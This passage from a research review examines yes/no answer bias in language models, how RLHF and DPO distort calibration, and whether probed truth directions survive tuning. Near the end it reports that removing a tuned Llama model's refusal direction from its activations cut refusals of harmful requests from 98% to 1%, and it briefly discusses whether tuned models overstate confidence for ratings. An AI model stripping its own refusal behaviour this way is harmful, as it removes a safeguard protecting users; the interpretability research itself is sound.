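Even the results on CREAK are weak evidence of deception. A badly misplaced threshold would produce an accuracy of 50.4%, and Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each experiment. They thought a better prompt would probably change the pattern of disagreements substantially, especially on CREAK. The later results on worked examples make that more plausible, since changing the prompt alone removed Qwen3-0.6B's offset.

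### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Psychologists have long had a way to separate how well someone discriminates from which answer they favour, called signal detection theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models. Let H be the share of "yes" items that a model answers with "yes", and FA the share of "no" items that it wrongly answers with "yes". The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

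d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. The criterion, c, measures its bias toward answering "yes" or "no", and is positive when the model favours "no". Suppose one model accepts 84% of true statements and 50% of false ones, while another accepts 50% of true statements and 16% of false ones. Both have an accuracy of 67% and a d′ of about 1, but their criteria are −0.5 and +0.5. The first would improve by saying "yes" less often, and the second by saying it more often.

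Dong and colleagues tested how well 44 open models judged whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Within a family, larger models had higher sensitivity. Their lean toward one answer was much less predictable, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned in opposite directions.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to show the human tendency to agree. Braun put 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts to five tuned models in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", while another asked whether it was valid, yes or no. In English, the yes-or-no version produced between 31% and 203% more negative answers than the neutral version. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

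Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, but this is doubtful where "no" meant agreement. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" meant that the clause was valid. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to 1,390 such questions, but it chose the equivalent option 2,915 times in the neutral version. If its answers had been consistent, it would have answered "no" more often, and the same is true of the other four models. The results fit a tendency to reject the statement at least as well as a tendency to say "no". Part of the effect could also come from the neutral version, which always listed the affirmative option first.

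Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that the format matters. They asked the same questions in yes-or-no form and as a choice between two fuller options. Models leaned further towards the negative answer when it was the word "no" than when it was a fuller option. The effect was strongest on questions where the model had no relevant knowledge, so a "no" may sometimes be little more than a default answer.

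Other models have the opposite default. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". They measured bias as accuracy on items where "yes" was right minus accuracy on items where "no" was right, so a model that always answers "yes" scores +1. Qwen3-0.6B scored +0.84, Claude Sonnet 4.6 +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Qwen3-4B scored −0.57, although its margins on Villuri and colleagues' logic items had been nearly centred, so the bias depends on the task as well as the model. Only nine of the 29 models answered more than half of each kind of item correctly. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, which probably lowered accuracy.

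The usual check for bias, which is to reverse the question and see whether the answer reverses too, can also miss a bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials with moral dilemmas on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang varied the question, the order of the options and the labels separately, to distinguish a bias toward the word "no" from a bias toward a position in the list or toward the verdict itself. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, almost all of it due to the word and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared nearly unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

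A lean of this kind can make a base model look much less capable than its tuned version. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, corrected for it by averaging the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" over 100 questions, half with each right answer, and subtracting these averages on all the other questions. With two answer words, this amounts to subtracting the average margin. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned Instruct version were:

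| Yes-or-no questions about | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.6% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 59.0% | 87.9% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |

Before the correction, the tuned model was ahead on every set, by 5 to 28 percentage points. Afterwards, it was at most 3 points ahead, and on two sets it was slightly behind. Most of the apparent benefit of tuning on these questions came from a better-placed threshold. The base model already distinguished true from false well, despite its low accuracy. These results cover only one pair of models and one prompt format. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one model or prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit only about 10% of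 the time.

### Where in the network the verdict forms

High accuracy is easier to interpret than low accuracy, since a model can't do well on a balanced test without distinguishing true statements from false ones. But high accuracy only shows that the final vector usually falls on the right side of the threshold, not which part of the network put it there.

Laubrock investigated this with activation patching, which involves copying activations between the base and tuned versions of a model, at chosen tokens and layers, and observing how the answers change. After instruction tuning, OLMo 2 and Apertus both judged negated statements almost perfectly. Tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it had mainly changed what happens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In OLMo 2, copying the tuned version's activations for the statement itself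 at layer 12 of 32 gave the base version 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, but copying the activations for the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10.

A verdict can also take shape at an earlier layer than the one where it becomes readable. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 41 models judging which of two answers was better. In the typical model, patching could reliably flip the verdict starting 58% of the way through the network, but when they applied the model's own output head to each layer's activations, the final verdict first appeared 91% of the way through. When models scored a single answer against a list of criteria, which is closer to a true-or-false question, patching changed the verdict only in the last tenth of the network.

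Mukherjee and Sitaram also caution that probes and patching, even together, do not establish that a model used the information the probe found to produce its answer. In their data, the depth at which patching first changed a model's verdict barely correlated with how much a probe improved on that verdict.

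## What RLHF does to the probability behind an answer

The margin also determines the probability the model gives each answer. RLHF adjusts these probabilities toward a target given by a short formula.

### The old probability times a factor for reward

In its usual form, RLHF looks for a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

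average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives, and it is zero if the two models are identical. β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given divergence from π₀.

For a single prompt, the solution takes only a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't gain anything. That requires r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, where r(y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives

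π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves

new log-odds = old log-odds + (r_A − r_B)/β

When there are only two possible answers, the margin equals the log-odds. Suppose the starting model gives "true" a probability of 0.80, which is a margin of 1.39, and β is 0.1. If the reward for "true" is 0.2 higher than for "false", the margin rises by 2 to 3.39 and the probability of "true" rises to 0.97. If the reward for "false" is 0.2 higher, the margin falls to −0.61 and the probability of "true" drops to 0.35, so the model now answers "false".

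Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the old probability as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, although this evidence is about reward rather than truth.

The formula describes an ideal end point. A real model may not reach it on any prompt, because it uses the same parameters for all of them, and most test questions never appear in training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the reward only marks outputs as valid or invalid and β is small, training tends to concentrate on fewer and fewer valid outputs instead of reaching the ideal mixture. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the 0.80 would become 1 or 0. DPO has the same target, because Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same formula.

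### Scaling, shifting and reordering

The reward difference can vary from statement to statement, and the pattern of variation determines what happens to the margins. Here is an invented example with two true and two false statements:

| | Obvious truth | Obscure truth | Tempting falsehood | Obvious falsehood | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before training | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 100% | 1 |
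| Scaled by 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −5 | 100% | 1 |
| Shifted by +1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% | 1 |
| Reordered | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 75% | 0.75 |

Scaling happens when the reward favours whichever answer was already more probable, in proportion to its lead. The model becomes more confident but gives the same answers. A shift happens when the reward favours one word by the same amount on every statement, for example because raters like to be agreed with. This changes the threshold offset. Reordering happens when the reward depends on something else about each statement, such as how popular a misconception is. In the last row, the reward has made the tempting falsehood more probable than the obscure truth.

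The scaling doesn't change accuracy, and the shift and the reordering both give 75%. Dividing every margin by 2.5 undoes the scaling, and subtracting 1 from every margin undoes the shift, but adjusting every margin by the same number can't undo the reordering.

A single probability doesn't show whether RLHF scaled the log-odds or shifted them. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.97, and so does adding 2. A second statement is needed to tell the two apart. If the starting model gives "true" a probability of 0.40, scaling lowers it to 0.27, while the shift raises it to 0.83 and changes the answer.

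### Calibration before and after RLHF

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model's average confidence in a group is 90% and 70% of the answers are right, that group's gap is 0.2.

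In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature of their RLHF-tuned models to correct poor calibration. The temperature is a number T that divides every logit before conversion to probabilities. It therefore divides the margin too, so at T = 2.5 a margin of 3.47 becomes 1.39, and a probability of 97% becomes 80%. This one temperature largely fixed calibration on three evaluations.

The result suggests that RLHF had mostly scaled these models' margins, because temperature can't correct a shift. For example, a shift of +2 moved the earlier statement's probability from 0.40 to 0.83, which is a margin of 1.59. Dividing that margin by 2.5 leaves 0.64, or a probability of 65%, so the model is less confident but still gives the wrong answer. However, a calibration curve pools many questions, so it could hide shifts in opposite directions. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick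 experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not repair.

OpenAI published a similar comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* the following year. On part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, roughly ten times as large. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

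In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that having the model state its confidence as a number partly gets around the problem. They compared the stated confidence with how often the model gave the same answer in ten tries, because OpenAI and Anthropic generally did not reveal the underlying probabilities. When GPT-4 listed four guesses and then gave a probability for each, its calibration error was 0.056 on the science questions of SciQ, down from 0.219 with the repeated-answer measure. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.445 to 0.198.

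Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its own answer was true or false and used the share of "True" replies as its confidence. On SciQ, the error with this method was 0.312, higher than the 0.256 for repeated answers and the 0.065 for stated confidence after four guesses.

Their results fit simple scaling less well than those of the 2022 experiment did. In Llama-2-70B, RLHF generally worsened both the calibration error and a measure of how much accuracy improves when the least confident answers are dropped. The second measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so a single temperature could not have restored it. On SciQ, a fitted temperature reduced GPT-4's calibration error only from 0.219 to 0.165. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because when all ten answers agree, the estimated probability is 100% at any temperature.

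### Why a reward for being right produces overconfidence

Models become overconfident even when the reward depends only on correctness, so the problem may not come entirely from raters, who sometimes prefer confident answers to correct ones.

Suppose a model can't tell 100 statements apart, and 80 of them are true. In pretraining, the penalty for giving "true" a probability of p averages −0.8 · log p − 0.2 · log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8, the actual frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property proper. If the model instead earns 1 point for each correct answer, its average reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest at p = 1, when the model always answers "true".

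A penalty for moving away from the starting model moderates this only slightly. "True" gets 0.6 more reward on average than "false", so with a penalty weight β of 0.1, the log-odds rise by 6 and the probability goes from 0.80 to 0.999, though only 80% of the answers are right. If the starting model is well calibrated, training always favors the more probable answer, and it shifts the log-odds more when the starting margin is larger. The margins therefore stay in the same order, much as they do under scaling.

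*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account with a comparison of three models descended from Mistral-7B. It found that the base model and a version with only supervised instruction tuning were better calibrated than the version that then went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike pretraining and supervised tuning, DPO does not use a proper penalty. The last two models differ only by the preference step, so comparing them gives more direct evidence about preference training than comparing a base model with a finished chatbot.

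Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed the same effect with rewards from an automatic checker. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on problems from a 2024 competition. The average probability it gave its own responses rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model's reasoning became more accurate. The reward did not use human preferences, so replacing human raters with a perfect judge of truth would not by itself make a model's probabilities trustworthy.

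### Newer models and a way to restore calibration

Few developers now publish the comparison that OpenAI made for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The best recent evidence therefore comes from smaller, open models.

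*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six such models on MMLU. Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the calibration error by 0.131. The chat format, which separates the user's turns from the model's, added another 0.027 to the error. The comparison covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

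They also asked the models whether each of the four options was correct, one at a time, and recorded the probability of "true". The tuned models used the chat format. The table gives the calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right option, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both.

| | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Brier score, base | Brier score, tuned |
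|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Both scores got worse in every model. The base version of Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated, with an error of 0.021, but this was because it barely distinguished right options from wrong ones. Its Brier score was almost exactly 0.1875, which is what a program would score by giving every option a probability of 25%. Such a program would also have a calibration error of zero.

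The tuned version has a different problem. A model that rejected every option with complete confidence would score only 0.25 on both measures, since a quarter of the options are right. To reach 0.65, the tuned version must have given high probabilities of "true" to many wrong options. No temperature would turn those verdicts into rejections, so rescaling the probabilities would not be enough to fix the problem.

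The lean towards "true" depends partly on who appears to have given the answer. On average, the tuned models gave an option a probability of being true that was 15.8 percentage points higher when the chat format presented it as the model's own earlier reply than when it came from the user. Three quarters of these options were wrong, so this looks more like a shift towards "true" than like sharpening. The same model can therefore give the same statement two quite different probabilities.

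Further supervised training can repair much of the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took the tuned version of Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same material from seven tasks, including BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. The AUC in this table is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one.

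| Further training | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ calibration error | BoolQ AUC | Average calibration error, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 0.149 | 0.817 | 0.163 |
| Supervised tuning | 89.3% | 0.013 | 0.839 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.7% | 0.120 | 0.819 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 89.2% | 0.105 | 0.761 | 0.117 |

Supervised tuning and DPO produced almost the same accuracy on BoolQ, but the calibration error was eight times as large after DPO, and the model's confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. More reinforcement learning reduced the error slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rise in accuracy.

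The difference matters if a program uses the model's confidence to decide when to look something up. With the original model, raising the lookup threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised tuning, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%.

Supervised tuning also raised the average AUC across the seven tasks from 0.806 to 0.879, so it did more than rescale the confidences. Some of that gain probably came from Xie and colleagues training and testing the model on the same kinds of question. GLM-4 9B had a calibration error of only 0.037 on BoolQ without any correction, so not every tuned model is badly calibrated to begin with.

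### Whether an answer's probability is a belief

OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 started an argument in 2023 about whether RLHF had damaged the model's factual knowledge. The charts showed the probabilities of the answer letters, which users normally don't see. Some readers mistook them for evidence that the model was overstating its confidence to users to get higher ratings.

One side of the argument held that this change should be expected in a helpful agent. An agent that considers A 80% likely and B 20% likely should answer "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answer "B" in a fifth of conversations. A base model's probabilities are predictions about what text comes next, and under a suitable prompt they come close to a degree of belief in each answer. After training to earn high ratings, the model's probabilities instead describe what it will say. The chance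 that it says "yes" therefore need not equal its credence in "yes", meaning how likely it takes "yes" to be correct.

The other side replied that only the facts should affect which answer to a plain yes-or-no question is best. If the reward worked like a proper penalty, the model's probability of saying "yes" would equal its credence in "yes". A gap would then suggest a fault in the reward or in how the question was asked. This side conceded that the gap might be harmless if one could recover calibrated probabilities by asking the model for them, but still thought training that rewards calibration directly would be useful.

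On the helpful-agent view, a probability of 0.99 for "true" predicts what the model will say but indicates very little about how strongly the evidence favours that answer. The more probable word can still indicate which answer the model takes to be correct, if training hasn't shifted or reordered the margins. Measuring the model's degree of confidence requires another source, such as its stated confidence or its activations. On the opposing view, answer probabilities could serve as beliefs, but only after training with a suitable reward and a check of their calibration.

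The helpful-agent view describes existing training better. If the reward depends only on which word the model produced, the average reward is a straight-line function of p, like 0.2 + 0.6p above. The average is therefore highest at p = 0 or p = 1, however accurately the reward marks the answers. Making the two probabilities match requires a reward that depends on p itself.

Asking a model to state its confidence isn't a dependable substitute for reading its probabilities. In 2026 tests on MMLU options, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that all six tuned models' stated percentages were worse calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to "true". For Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error was 0.414 for stated percentages and 0.113 for the probability of "true". These results don't contradict those of Tian and colleagues, because the models were smaller than GPT-4 and had to assess wrong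 options as well as their preferred answer.

Developers can train a model's calibration separately from its accuracy. Ma and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the parameter changes that raise an overconfident model's accuracy conflict with those that reduce its calibration error. Earlier methods that combined both goals in one reward had improved calibration but lost accuracy. The researchers therefore had the model write its confidence after its solution, rewarded each separately, and based the confidence reward partly on how often the model solved the same problem over several attempts. Across five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy was about as high as under ordinary reinforcement learning.

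## Whether the internal truth direction survives tuning

Tuning can badly distort the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but it seems to change the truth direction in the model's activations much less. Researchers have mostly compared models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these, a probe trained on the base version usually works about as well on the tuned version as one trained on the tuned version itself. This is good evidence that a tuned model's activations still contain information about truth, at least for short factual statements.

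### How to find a truth direction

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to average a model's activations on true statements and subtract the average on false ones. Suppose the activations had only two entries. Two true statements produce (2, 3) and (4, 1), which average (3, 2). Two false ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The truth direction is the difference, (2, 1).

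The dot product of a new statement's activations with this direction gives a score for how far along the direction the statement lies. The true average scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 and the false average scores 3, so the cutoff halfway between them is 5.5. A new statement at (2.5, 2) scores 7 and counts as true, while one at (1.5, 1) scores 4 and counts as false.

Marks and Tegmark introduced this probe in 2023 under the name mass-mean probing, although other researchers had already steered models along such a difference. The usual alternative, logistic regression, fits the boundary that best separates the two groups. If another property overlaps with truth in the activations, the fitted direction tilts to cancel the interference. The tilted direction may classify statements well, but it is a worse guide to how the model represents truth.

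Their causal tests, which shifted LLaMA-2 models' activations along a truth direction, bore this out. In the example, adding (2, 1) to the average false statement turns it into the average true one. The tests used statements about Spanish words and directions learned from other topics. With D as the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), Marks and Tegmark measured

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

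An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. A direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter one. With logistic regression, the effects were only 0.33 and 0.61, even though its probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately.

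A direction that flips a model's answers is not necessarily a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also learned a direction from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes based on this direction did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets, yet shifting activations along it had an effect of about 0.7 in both models. This may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable text.

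### Base and tuned versions compared

Du and colleagues tested whether tuning changes any of this in the base, instruction-tuned and final Instruct versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and of Mistral-7B.

They first used activation patching to look for where each version stores the relevant knowledge. With pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", they copied one activation vector at a time from the true sentence into the false one and recorded how far the margin moved towards "TRUE". This showed which layers and tokens matter. In every version, the tokens were mainly the subject, the object and the last token.

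Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions had correlations of 0.98 or higher. One set came from the instruction-tuning data, so the agreement extended to facts that tuning covered. The correlations slightly overstate the maps' similarity, because Du and colleagues set values in the weaker half of each map's range to zero before comparing them. At individual positions, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

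Activations copied from the base version almost always worked in the tuned version, but those copied from the tuned version often failed in the base version. The tuned models could evidently still use the base models' representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base models could not use.

Du and colleagues then computed a truth direction for each version and compared them by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the base direction is (2, 1) and the tuned direction is (3, 1), the similarity is 0.99. If the tuned direction is (−1, 2), the similarity is 0, and the new averages have the same position along the old direction. Du and colleagues found high similarity among all three Llama versions.

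A more practical test is to use the base version's direction on the tuned version. Du and colleagues learned each direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They also added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, to flip the model's answer. Their intervention effect is the share of the greatest possible change that this achieved. With D as before and D′ as its value after the intervention:

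effect on false statements = (D′ − D) / (1 − D)

effect on true statements = (D − D′) / (1 + D)

If D for false statements rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5 / 1.8, or 0.83. This standard is stricter than Marks and Tegmark's because an effect of 1 requires complete certainty in the wrong answer. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Statements about | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct | Effect on Instruct, own direction | Effect on Instruct, base direction |
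|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mixed scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base version's probe averaged 93.2% accuracy on the Instruct version, against 92.7% for the Instruct version's own probe. The base direction also flipped the Instruct version's answers about as well as the Instruct direction did, and slightly better on five of the six sets. For "The city of Paris is in China", either direction changed the Instruct version's answer from "FALSE" with certainty to "TRUE" with a probability of 0.94.

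On the cities data, the base probe was much more accurate on the Instruct version (95.9%) than on the base model (81.1%). Tuning may have moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or it may only have shifted all the activations so that the probe's threshold worked better.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar rise in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained probes on activations from Llama-2-7B-chat across 41 datasets, then fine-tuned the whole model to judge whether answers were correct. Without retraining the probes, they found that accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 70.5% to 74.5% for the difference-of-means probe and from 69.2% to 75.2% for the logistic regression probe. But this fine-tuning taught the model to judge truth and started from a chat model, so we can infer little from it about the effect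 of training on human preferences.

Du and colleagues found nearly the same results for the final version of Mistral-7B. The base probe was at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the final version's own probe, and up to 4.7 points more accurate. The intervention effects differed by at most 0.02.

The instruction-tuned Mistral is a possible counterexample. Its probes did no better than guessing, so Du and colleagues left it out of this part of the study. The model also gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements that denied a Spanish word's meaning. Tuning may have damaged its representation of truth, or the probes may have failed for another reason. Either way, the results for the remaining models show only that a truth direction can survive tuning.

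### The refusal direction changes more

If tuning changes a model only slightly, we would expect the directions before and after to be similar. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared tuned models from four families with their base versions. Tuning had changed every tensor (array of parameters), but blocks of parameters before and after tuning had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. If every direction survived in the same way, the survival of the truth direction would be little evidence that tuning preserves that direction in particular.

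Du and colleagues therefore applied the same subtraction to refusals, using 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base version's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the two tuned versions. The Instruct version refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations lowered this to 1%, but removing the base version's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding the Instruct version's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base version's direction made it refuse only 8%.

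Small changes to the parameters can therefore replace a direction, and the method can detect the change, which makes the truth results more convincing. The results also make sense given the purpose of the training, since developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, whereas a base model already has to represent many facts to predict text.

The contrast is less clear in some other models. The base direction made Llama's instruction-tuned version refuse 85% of harmless requests. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% that resulted from removing the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues count this model as a failed transfer, but these results suggest that part of its refusal direction existed before tuning.

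They also examined whether "entropy neurons", which affect the answer probabilities much as temperature does, explain why tuning changes models' confidence. At least eight of the ten neurons they identified in each model were the same before and after tuning, so these neurons don't explain the change.

### Truth or the coming answer

What a direction represents depends partly on where in the text researchers read the activations. Marks and Tegmark found one influential group of activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and another at the end of the whole prompt, where the output head already decoded the activations into words like "true". They took their directions from the first group and did not ask the model to judge the statements, so the directions were less likely to reflect only the answer the model was about to give.

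Du and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting accounts of how they learned the truth directions. According to the main text, they gave the model four examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:", and read the activations at the last token. According to an appendix, they used the statements alone. If the main text is right, the direction may partly encode the word the model is about to produce. In that case, the match between the base and tuned versions would partly show that both prepare the word "TRUE" in the same way.

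The truth direction found in a model can depend heavily on whether the prompt asks for a judgement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared directions learned from bare statements with directions learned when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. For factual recall, the two were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, yet probes trained on bare statements still worked reasonably well when the prompt included the question.

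It seems odd that a probe can transfer to activations whose own truth direction is almost perpendicular to it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along a much smaller number of directions. Most of a probe's weights therefore hardly affect its verdicts, but they still count towards ordinary cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues corrected for this with

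weighted similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two directions and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the test activations vary. For example, (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98. But if the activations vary only in the first entry, both directions rank every statement identically, and the weighted similarity is 1.

The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary one explained 56%. Du and colleagues' transferred probes and interventions are therefore better evidence than their cosine similarities that the truth direction survived.

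Ying and colleagues also tested whether truth directions affect which facts a model recalls. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured the log-probability of the right answer to a factual question minus that of a wrong one. Shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Shifting them along a direction that worked across all kinds of statement lowered the difference by 0.07.

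These effects are far smaller than Du and colleagues' near-complete reversals of "TRUE" and "FALSE". The experiments also differed in other ways, including the layers they altered, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, a direction that strongly controls a one-word verdict may have little influence on a model's free-form answers.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Subtracting averages treats truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake because a model may have no information either way. They tested seven base models and nine chat models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".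 A difference-of-means probe gave high scores to some of these statements, so it was measuring something other than what the model had learned to be true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three linear probes, each separating one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. During training, their method selects the tokens with the strongest signal instead of always using the last one. It then combines the three scores into probabilities and makes no prediction when none of the classes fits clearly. They found a distinct signal for "neither", and the signals for true and false were not always opposites. A low score on a truth probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the statement as false.

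In the 2025 version of their paper, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reported that linear probes worked better on chat models than on base models. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that accuracy on statements about cities was higher for Llama's tuned version. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained new probes for each model, so their result suggests that tuning makes truth easier to read from the activations. It doesn't show that the direction stays the same.

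The same version suggested that some models trained with RLHF, or trained to imitate another model, may need nonlinear probes, which can separate groups that a straight boundary cannot. Since the study used only linear probes, it could not show that nonlinear ones would do better. A later revision dropped both claims from its abstract and left open whether nonlinear probes are needed. If some tuned models need them, a failed difference-of-means probe would not prove that tuning had destroyed the information.

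### Larger models and separate training stages

Ying and colleagues extended the comparison of base and tuned models to 70 billion parameters, using true and false statements including definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction. In the tuned Llama-3.3-70B, probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and generally worked well on the others. In every pair of models, truth was easiest to read at the same layer before and after tuning. In later layers, probe performance fell more in base models than in tuned ones.

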